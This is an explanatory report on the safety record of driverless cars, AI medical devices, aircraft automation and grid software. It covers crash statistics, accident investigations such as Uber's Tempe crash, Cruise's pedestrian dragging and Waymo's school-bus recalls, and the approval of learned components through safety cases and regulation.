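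Mary Cummings, an engineering professor, compared driverless cars with Californian ride-hailing drivers and got results less favourable to the driverless cars. The comparison is good in principle because both do the same job. Waymo's researchers reply that the state has no standard for what ride-hailing companies must report, so the companies' figures probably omit minor crashes, and that the figures don't separate injuries from scratches.

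Robotaxis also drive empty between customers, when a crash cannot injure anyone inside them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed all companies' federal reports on automated driving systems. Among the more serious crashes, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. When Jang looked only at driverless cars with people aboard, the figure rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about two-fifths of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which they go off have also fallen by 82 per cent. This convincingly answers the claim that empty cars account for most of the benefit.

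Other differences are harder to remove. Human mileage comes as a yearly average, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day. None of its five areas has much snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo also combines results from all its software versions, so the record shows only their average performance, and a new fault could go unnoticed in it for months.

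Crash counts also leave out dangerous mistakes that hurt nobody, such as the illegal school bus passing that the NTSB is investigating.

It is fair to criticize the industry for disclosing safety data selectively, but the criticism is weaker for Waymo. The company chooses which comparisons to highlight, but the law requires it to report crashes, and it publishes each report's identifying number so that others can repeat the analysis.

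### Other companies and missing miles

The federal order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues wrote in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (December 2025) that, as far as they knew, only Waymo had published its crashes and mileage in enough detail for outsiders to calculate a crash rate.

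Jang tried to avoid this problem by studying the mix of crashes instead of their frequency. Every two-car rear-end crash has one car that strikes and one that is struck, so human drivers as a group do each equally often. Driverless cars were the striking car about once for every eight times they were struck. Excluding Waymo, the ratio was one to seven, but the uncertainty interval ran from zero to nearly one in two. The method assumes that a car gets struck in proportion to how much it drives, and Waymo's researchers doubt that this holds for driverless cars, which may brake differently from people. The method also cannot show whether a fleet crashes too often overall.

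In the federal file, Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, whereas Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, entered a remote operator. Selecting "none" for 2021 to 2024 therefore returns 455 Waymo crashes and only one from any other company. Towing is also no guide to severity. The file records 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did, because companies collect any car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

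Companies write the descriptions of their own crashes, and Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the descriptions. In 18 per cent of the airbag crashes that Jang checked, the company ticked the airbag box on the form but did not mention the airbag in its description.

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car, and withheld its crash descriptions that year as confidential business information. The safety figures it promotes are for Autopilot, its supervised system. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla claimed one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot, against a US average of one per 702,000. But people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer, and the driver can correct its mistakes. Tesla also counted only crashes that set off an airbag or similar restraint, while the national average includes many milder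 ones.

China has no public file of individual robotaxi crashes like the American one. Baidu, which runs one of the largest services there, stated in November 2025 that its cars averaged about one airbag deployment per 10 million kilometres, or 0.16 per million miles. Waymo's rate per million miles is 0.05 counting only airbags in its own cars and 0.29 counting airbags in any vehicle involved. Baidu's rate is therefore either about three times Waymo's or a little over half of it, depending on which airbags Baidu counted. Neither comparison adjusts for differences in the streets where the cars drive.

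### Recalls of medical devices

American regulators publish a list of authorised medical devices that use AI, which researchers can match against recalls. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues did this in 2025 for 950 devices and found that 60 of them accounted for 182 recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, and most of the recalled devices had reached the market without a clinical trial.

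A recall in this sense can be a software correction and doesn't necessarily take the device out of use. The list also includes whole scanners with one AI feature, so a recall may be due to a faulty cable or screen rather than the AI. A device that has not been recalled may be reliable, or its errors may have gone unnoticed. A tumour missed by the software looks like any other missed tumour unless someone checks what the software had marked.

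Reports of harm from AI medical devices can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody records how many times each device was used. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. Doctors and patients can choose whether to report, and they first have to suspect the software. A 2023 study by David Lyell and colleagues found only 266 reports involving machine-learning devices, and 82 per cent of those concerned the data going into the software, such as a poor image. Boris Babic and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the reporting system was inadequate for judging the safety of AI devices.

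### Aircraft and power grids

Aviation has the most thorough reporting of the four sectors. American operators must notify investigators of accidents and certain serious incidents, including collision-avoidance alerts that a crew had to obey to avoid a substantial risk of collision. Airlines also report defects, with the name and number of the part. Pilots and controllers can report mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and they usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. NASA warns that these voluntary reports cannot be used to measure how often something happens.

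None of these record systems has a standard field to show whether a learned component was involved. An analyst could search by part number, but would first have to find out which parts contain learned components. The missing field matters little while such components are rare, and it would be easy to add before they become common.

Power companies in the United States must report major disturbances, for example when at least 50,000 customers lose supply for an hour or more. North American utilities also report every time a protection relay fails to act or acts when it shouldn't, along with the total number of operations. Together these counts give a true failure rate, which the medical reports cannot. The standard causes include wrong settings, faulty logic and failed communications, but there is no category for a learned component. A poor AI forecast that left the grid short of reserve would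 appear in these records only if a large disturbance followed and the utility chose to mention the forecast.

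## Accident and defect investigations

Crash records rarely explain why an accident happened. Investigators spend months or years on a single case trying to find out, reading the machine's logs, examining its parts and interviewing the people who designed and ran it. None of the cases below involved an attacker, so they concern verification, validity and control, and most involve more than one.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

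On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the official account. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 100 metres away, but it classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never as a pedestrian. According to *Blind Spot*, the software restarted its tracking each time the label changed, so it could not tell that she was moving into the car's path.

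The software detected an imminent crash 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and to rely on the safety driver instead. The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Braking 1.2 seconds before impact would still have helped. The car was then about 21 metres away and travelling at 40 mph. With the invented car's brakes (a delay of 0.3 seconds, then deceleration of 7 metres per second squared), it would have hit her at about 22 mph. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated in 2011 that a pedestrian's risk of death is about 10 per cent at 23 mph and 50 per cent at 42 mph.

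The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also blamed Uber for making inattention likely and dangerous. Uber could review video of its drivers but rarely did, and it had switched off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one less than five months before the crash.

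The more serious failure was one of control. Developers have to expect unfinished software to misclassify things, which is why they put a person in the car. Leaving Volvo's automatic braking on would have provided a runtime safeguard that did not depend on that person. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. A track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing, could also have exposed the classification fault before the crash. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

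### Cruise's harmful fallback

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the car correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian before the impact but then misclassified the crash as a side collision, which led it to pull over instead of staying where it was. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the car misjudged its position and did not recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and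 lower legs the whole time, but the software did not track them.

Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor collision, because a stopped car can cause another crash. But the designers had not made sure that the car would first rule out a person underneath it. Moving with someone underneath can kill them, which is far worse than blocking a lane unnecessarily. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the car should move only when the chance that somebody is underneath is below one in 10,000. The car had just lost sight of a pedestrian directly in front of it, so there was no basis for assuming the chance was that low. Testers could have caught the fault by simulating a crash in which the pedestrian ends up under the car and continuing the simulation after the impact. Cruise recalled 950 cars that November to change the behaviour.

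Cruise also mishandled its reporting of the crash. California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, the department said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports Cruise's explanation, which came from a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, that it had tried to show regulators the full 45-second video but internet problems had cut it short. The legal scholar Smith (2024) pointed out that Cruise and its owner, General Motors, were both clients of the firm, and that the firm's report left out General Motors' internal discussions. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence the federal investigation.

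A regulator must find out what a company's software did before ordering the company to correct it. For a driverless car, most of the evidence is in the company's own logs and video.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until it has finished loading. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a driverless Waymo failed to wait in Atlanta in September 2025. The car came out of a side street and stopped beside the bus. It then drove around the front, close to students who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an evaluation on 17 October. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

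According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault involved a software feature designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. The feature had not caused this problem until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, some cars waiting for a school bus drove on because the software calculated that they were in the bus's way.

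The fault was partly one of validity, because the car was following a reasonable requirement in a situation where the law required the opposite. A tester could have run both the August release and its predecessor in front of a simulated bus, and kept the bus stationary long enough for the new version to stop waiting and proceed. A simple runtime rule against moving while a stop arm is out would have added a further defence. Waymo describes an onboard layer that blocks paths that break traffic law, but did not explain in the filing why that layer failed to block these paths.

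Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November, the Austin school district's lawyer wrote that five violations had occurred since 5 November and demanded that Waymo stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some cars may not have received the fix before those five incidents, so the incidents do not show that it failed. On 24 November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had stopped driving at those times and whether it planned a recall. By then the district had documented 19 incidents.

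In early December, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. Waymo filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. The filing listed 12 related citations, the last on 14 November, and no collisions. That month Waymo also took two cars to a four-hour test with seven of the district's buses. The district reported two or three more violations afterwards, and had counted 24 in all by mid-January.

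One of these later violations, on 12 January 2026, had a different immediate cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop, but it drove on after a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" to its query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Changing how the car weighs the risk of blocking a bus cannot prevent this error, so a company that fixes one cause still has to check for others with the same result.

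On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the filing, in which the agency states that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, and it could then seek a new or wider recall. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), the company also promised to answer the agency's questions and welcomed further talks about how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

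The word "majority" can mislead, because the period after the fix is much longer than the period before it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months. If the fix prevented three-quarters of the incidents, the remaining quarter would add up to 2.25 months' worth at the old rate over the nine or so school months since, which is enough for a majority. But if the incidents stopped in March, as Waymo's reply may suggest, those after the fix all fell within four months. They would then make up a majority only if they had continued at more than half the old rate, assuming a fleet of constant size. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth.

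Comparing Waymo with human drivers is no easier. Cameras on Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or perhaps 3,500 in the half school year in which Waymo's cars made 24, about one in every 146. Waymo's cars did better than other drivers only if they made up more than one in 146 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and neither the company nor the district has published that share.

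### The Boeing 737 MAX

The automation involved in the two 737 MAX crashes was conventional software with no learned component. Boeing had added a program called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when its angle to the oncoming air seemed too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who lost control. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew switched off the motor MCAS was using, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but the aircraft was already flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They switched the motor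 back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

MCAS behaved as Boeing had specified, given the sensor reading it received, so a proof that the code met its specification would not have prevented either crash. The mistake was in Boeing's assumptions. Boeing had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic", and expected pilots to recognise and correct the problem within a few seconds.

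Boeing had tested this expectation in a simulator, but the NTSB found in September 2019 that the tests had only made the nose go down, without reproducing the sensor failure that would cause this in flight. That failure also shook the control column to warn of a stall and set off speed and altitude warnings, so the crews had to work out which of several alarms mattered. A much better test would have fed a false sensor reading into the complete simulator, with ordinary airline pilots at the controls. A crew flying the Lion Air aircraft the evening before its crash faced the same fault and landed safely, but this shows only that pilots could respond correctly, not that Boeing could rely on them to do so.

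Boeing's revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the measured angle becomes too steep, and never more strongly than a pilot can counter with the control column. A designer could apply the same three limits to a neural network.

### Surgical navigation

In February 2026, Reuters investigated injuries involving the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. The system had been on sale for about three years when its maker, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning in 2021. Before the change, the US Food and Drug Administration had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and harmful events, and at least ten people had been injured by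 November 2025. In most of the injury reports, the system had allegedly shown an instrument in the wrong place. Two patients had strokes after a surgeon damaged an artery.

Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, replied that no credible evidence causally links the system or its AI to the injuries. It argued that the reports show only that a surgeon was using TruDi when something went wrong.

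The company is right that the reports do not prove cause. Nobody has published how many operations used the system before and after 2021, and if the number rose twelvefold, the rate of reports barely changed. A navigation system can also show the wrong position for reasons unrelated to AI, for example because the patient's head has moved relative to the scan. But the same gaps make it impossible to rule out the software as a cause. If the system kept a full log of each operation, an engineer could replay one in which a patient was injured with the learned component switched off and see whether the displayed position changed. The maker could also have measured position errors on model heads with the old and new versions before releasing the update, and published the results.

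### Two blackouts

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The alarm program in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stopped working at 14:14, and the operators did not know. Over the next hour and a half, three of the company's high-voltage lines touched trees and disconnected, but the operators saw no alarms and assumed that nothing was wrong. Just after 16:05, a relay disconnected a fourth line, and within about eight minutes the failure had spread from Ohio to Ontario and New York.

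The joint US-Canadian task force blamed FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own grid, its operators' lack of awareness, its failure to trim trees, and weak support from the regional coordinator. An analyst at the coordinator had repaired a monitoring program and forgotten to switch its automatic updates back on.

The alarm fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when two parts of a program use the same data at almost the same moment. A manager at GE Energy, which supplied the software, told the news site SecurityFocus in 2004 that the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the fault. By the calculation behind the 3/*p* rule, that record supports only a claim of less than one such failure per million hours. A simple runtime check would have given more protection. If the alarm program had sent a signal every minute to a separate device, the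 device could have sounded a warning when the signals stopped.

Before the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, voltage in southern Spain rose until power plants began to disconnect to protect themselves. Some of those plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so losing them pushed it higher and made further disconnections more likely. More than 2,000 megawatts of generation disconnected within about 20 seconds, and the rest of the peninsula's grid collapsed seconds later.

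An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that this chain of rising voltage was new in a major European blackout. The Spanish government concluded in June 2025 that too little equipment had been available to control voltage, that some conventional plants had not done their required share, and that some plants had disconnected too early. The grid operator and the power companies still blamed each other.

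Engineers could look for such a chain in advance by simulating the whole grid at high voltage with every plant's actual disconnection settings. They would need to run the same test before hundreds of solar farms adopted the same learned controller, since the farms might all react the same way at once.

Neither investigation blamed a learned component, and no public inquiry appears to have attributed a blackout to a learned controller. This is weak evidence that such controllers are safe, because so few are in use.

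### Causes without rates

Investigators usually take up a case because somebody died or the failure made the news. They rarely examine near misses that nobody noticed, or the many trips on which the same design worked. Their cases therefore can't show how often a failure happens, and a vivid one can make a rare failure seem common.

The preventive checks also look more obvious in hindsight. After the Cruise crash, any engineer could write a test with a pedestrian under the car, but beforehand it would have been one of thousands of unlikely scenarios that engineers had limited time to test. Some checks, such as comparing two sensors or confirming that an alarm program is still running, are more general and do not need such foresight.

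Investigators can also agree on the facts but disagree about their importance. Ethiopia's final report on the second 737 MAX crash focused on MCAS, and American and French investigators objected that it paid too little attention to how the crew flew the aircraft. The NTSB listed the Uber driver's inattention as the probable cause and the company's safety culture as a contributing factor, but another investigator could reasonably reverse the two.

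Investigators can examine a danger before it hurts anyone. For example, bus cameras, a news video and Waymo's monitoring revealed the company's school-bus fault.

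## Safety cases and approval before deployment

The people who approve a system have to judge its safety before it is deployed, from evidence that is always incomplete. For a vehicle, this evidence may include proofs about a neural network, crash rates from a simulator, some track tests and a trial with drivers. In many industries the developer must combine the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

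Safety cases spread after disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025). A safety case contains a claim, evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim, and a good one also records doubts.

Suppose a drone maker claims that its battery won't fail in flight because it has worked on 500 test flights. A report of a battery that did fail would directly contradict the claim. A critic might also point out that all 500 flights took place in summer. That would weaken the link between the evidence and the claim, though it wouldn't show that the battery will fail in winter. Safety engineers call both kinds of doubt defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives a similar example, the argument that a drone will receive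 its control signal in the air because it receives the signal on the ground.

### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

The University of York's AMLAS method is a widely used recipe for the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

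1. Work out how the component could contribute to an accident in the whole system.
2. Turn this into requirements that engineers can measure. "Identify pedestrians near the crossing" might become a rule that the box the network draws around a person is at most 10 per cent too large in any dimension.
3. Specify the data, including how well they must cover the operating domain, then collect and check them.
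4. Train the network and choose the best version.
5. Verify it with tests or proofs, using data that the developers have never seen.
6. Install it, test the whole system, and monitor in use whether the assumptions still hold.

Each stage produces a piece of the written argument. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) followed all six stages for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator, and published the complete safety case. SMIRK is designed for a country road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar detects an object ahead, a neural network uses the camera image to determine whether it is a person. A second network, part of what the team calls a safety cage, rejects images unlike the training data so that the car doesn't brake unnecessarily.

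A much shortened version of the case looks like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are the right ones | A hazard workshop and a formal review | They rely on the driver to brake if SMIRK misses someone |
| The network finds pedestrians | It missed about 3 per cent within 50 metres, and the limit was 7 | It missed 22 per cent of those who were partly hidden |
| It doesn't mistake other objects for pedestrians | The safety cage rejected every such object within 80 metres | All the objects were simple shapes, such as cones and pyramids |
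| The whole system works | It braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and in none of the 13 with other objects | All the tests used one simulator |

Together, these four claims are meant to support the top claim, that the car starts emergency braking if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian.

The third claim is the weakest. It covers everything on a country road that isn't a person, including deer, signposts and bin bags, but the evidence covers only a few geometric shapes. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises because their simulator contains only what someone has added to it. Neither the 13 object scenarios nor a repeat of them with small random changes produced a false stop. Even if those 26 runs were a random sample of real encounters, they would rule out only false-stop rates above about 11 per cent. The team considered false stops especially hard for a driver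 to counteract.

Publishing the case also lets outsiders check the details. The safety cage cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but it raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 210 to 2,972. One requirement is that in 99 per cent of five-image sequences, the network may miss a pedestrian in at most one image, which allows 1 per cent of sequences to fail. The results table allows 3 per cent. With the cage, 2.3 per cent failed, so SMIRK meets the limit in the table but not the one in the requirement.

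The top claim is also weaker than it seems. In one scenario, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. The test still counted as a pass because the car was only required to start braking. Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

AMLAS covers only the learned component and takes the safety requirements for the whole car as given. The American standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the whole vehicle and assumes nobody is supervising it, so a developer could not rely on a driver as SMIRK does. UL 4600 sets out what a good safety case must address, with long lists of hazards and mistakes to consider. "We're not standardizing the product," its main author, Philip Koopman, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The scope statement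 in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

### What machine learning cannot yet supply

A safety case can expose missing evidence, but engineers may have no method for producing it. The National Academies concluded in their 2025 study that putting learned components into physical systems safely requires a new engineering discipline, drawn from machine learning and safety engineering. Machine-learning researchers usually start with a fixed collection of data and try to raise average accuracy, but safety engineers need to keep risk (the severity of each harm combined with its probability) below a level society tolerates, even when conditions change.

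SMIRK shows why the average isn't enough. Partly hidden pedestrians appeared in only 0.5 per cent of the verification images. If they made up half the pedestrians the car met, as they might in a town with parked cars, the network would miss about 12 per cent of them all instead of 3 per cent. The committee wants researchers to build public data sets that divide a task into scenarios and rate the harm in each. A network would have to stay below the tolerable risk for any plausible mix of those scenarios.

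The rest of the committee's research agenda follows from the same problem. The committee calls for better ways to specify training data, to learn under changing conditions, and to catch networks that rely on coincidences in the data. It also calls for explanations that engineers can produce at scale and trustworthy measures of uncertainty, such as a range of paths that a cyclist might take. The committee found that verification methods were orders of magnitude behind the perception models in current use. This still seems to be the case, since the vision transformers in the 2026 competition were tiny.

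### Aircraft

Europe has the most developed plan for approving learned components in aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts applications by how much they leave to a person. EASA (2026) described the levels to Asian and Pacific regulators in September:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information automatically, with no link to decisions |
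| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Works with a person, and may act automatically under that person's oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

Daedalean's camera system, which warns a pilot about other aircraft, fits Level 1. How much evidence a developer must supply depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the output. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, which is consistent with the experiments on drivers and radiologists.

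For the learned component, the agency's 2024 guidance replaces tracing requirements to code, which doesn't work for a trained model, with a process called learning assurance. The developer first sets requirements for the component and its data, then collects the data and checks that they are correct and representative. After training, the developer verifies the model, converts it into the form that will run on the aircraft, and verifies it again because the conversion can change its outputs. Finally, the developer checks independently that the data and training met the requirements. This process gives inspectors a record of the choices that produced the model, but it doesn't explain why each weight has its particular value.

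EASA has applied its guidance to individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product that the general rules don't cover. It is now turning the guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. Ryan reported that the proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, that comments closed in March 2026, and that the agency had not responded to them as of September. A second proposal will adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation.

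In June 2026 the agency also released a draft concept paper on Level 3 (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts, and considers operations where the responsible person is elsewhere or absent. Reinforcement learning makes the data harder to check because the system generates its own, usually in a simulator, so an inspector has to judge the simulator as well as the network.

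The aviation industry is writing its own standard, to be published as both ED-324 and ARP6983 (formerly AS6983), through a joint committee of EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States. EASA listed the committee's work as unfinished in 2024, and researchers who prepared evidence for an ACAS Xu controller in 2026 still treated the standard as forthcoming. In the United States, the FAA's 2024 roadmap favours working within the existing approval system and starting with low-risk uses before moving to higher-risk ones.

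### Cars: approval or self-certification

Three international standards cover different causes of failure in a car. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken radar cable or a programming error. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as when a car's camera and network overlook a person in a dark coat. It also covers misuse that the maker could foresee. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance specific to AI, including how to set requirements for a learned component, choose its data, and analyse its errors. In the dark coat example, an engineer would use it to investigate why the training images contained so few people in dark coats. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for self-driving cars, and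 recommends two other standards that cover the whole system.

Countries differ more over who checks the result. In Europe, a government authority must approve each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. A United Nations forum extended this approach to driverless cars on 24 June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, with a safety case and an audited safety management system. They must also test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and report on the cars after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

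The forum adopted two versions, one for countries with type approval and one for a wider group that includes the United States. The second version doesn't bind American carmakers by itself, because each country has to put it into effect through its own rule-making (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA writes the safety standards and can investigate afterwards. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in its Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had told NHTSA that the car met every applicable standard, and NHTSA opened an audit the day the service began. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of cars at about 1,000. Among other questions, the audit covers how far Tesla relied on its own judgement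 that some standards, written for cars with drivers, don't apply to the Cybercab.

Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox instead asked NHTSA for permission and received it in July, according to *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026). *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that NHTSA is rewriting its standards, including those for brake pedals and mirrors, but that the existing ones stay in force until it finishes. In November, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Tesla had answered the agency's 21 questions, but that the public version of the answers contained no information.

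The audit concerns a legal question about equipment, so a Cybercab could pass it and still drive badly. The federal standards contain no driving test for robotaxis, though states can add their own checks, as California does with its permits. Self-certification doesn't make a car unsafe, since Waymo built its good crash record under the same federal system. But outsiders can judge Waymo because it publishes its crashes and mileage, and they have no comparable basis for judging the Cybercab.

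### Medical software that changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, but a machine-learning component may need an update every few months, and a full review each time could delay improvements. In 2022 Congress therefore allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

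A plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, sets out how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of an eye-screening program might plan to support a new camera. The plan would specify how many patients to photograph with it, what sensitivity and specificity the program must reach, and how to inform clinics. If the program passes, the maker can release the update without a new submission. The plan doesn't cover the change if the program fails, or if the maker wants the program to detect a different disease.

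Comparing each update with the version the FDA reviewed prevents small losses in sensitivity from adding up. If the plan instead allowed each version to be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive than the last, five updates could reduce sensitivity from 87 to 77 per cent even though each one passed. The tests also have to use new patients, because a maker who reuses the same test set will gradually fit the software to it.

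A change plan usually relies on accuracy tests. That seems a reasonable compromise for a small change like a new camera, but a change that would alter how doctors treat patients may need a new clinical trial.

### Power grids and the EU AI Act

No authority approves control-room AI for power grids the way the FDA approves medical devices. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding standards, but they apply to the companies that own and run the grid, not to their software suppliers. This makes some sense, because the same program can be harmless on one network and dangerous on another. The companies must run the grid so that losing any single line or generator won't start a chain of failures, and they must leave the decisions to certified operators. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations also treats the software as an aid to those operators.

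Some grid equipment needs product tests. For instance, laboratories check that a solar inverter stays connected during a brief voltage dip. But testing one inverter can't show how hundreds will behave together, which was the danger in the Iberian blackout. A grid company that wants to use a learned controller could write a safety case for its own network, with simulations of that network as the main evidence.

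The EU's AI Act will come closer to product regulation. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, and requires the provider to manage risks, check data, keep records and allow for human oversight. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need outside approval under EU law, such as many medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Providers of grid AI will mostly assess their own compliance, so the process is closer to American self-certification than to type approval. The requirements for aircraft and cars come through their own sectors' laws, which is why EASA presents its November 2025 proposal as a response to the Act.

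### Paperwork or missing evidence

Regulators are relying more on safety cases while researchers dispute whether they work. The best-known critic is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Hawkins, who develops safety case methods at York, takes three of her objections seriously. The first is confirmation bias, because a team that has to argue that its system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The second is that teams often write the case after finishing the design, when it is too late to change anything. The third is that many teams treat the case as just a document to file.

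Critics and supporters of safety cases both cite the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry called the aircraft's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool". MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the accident to illustrate a culture in which people write about safety instead of working on it. But Haddon-Cave also concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper care.

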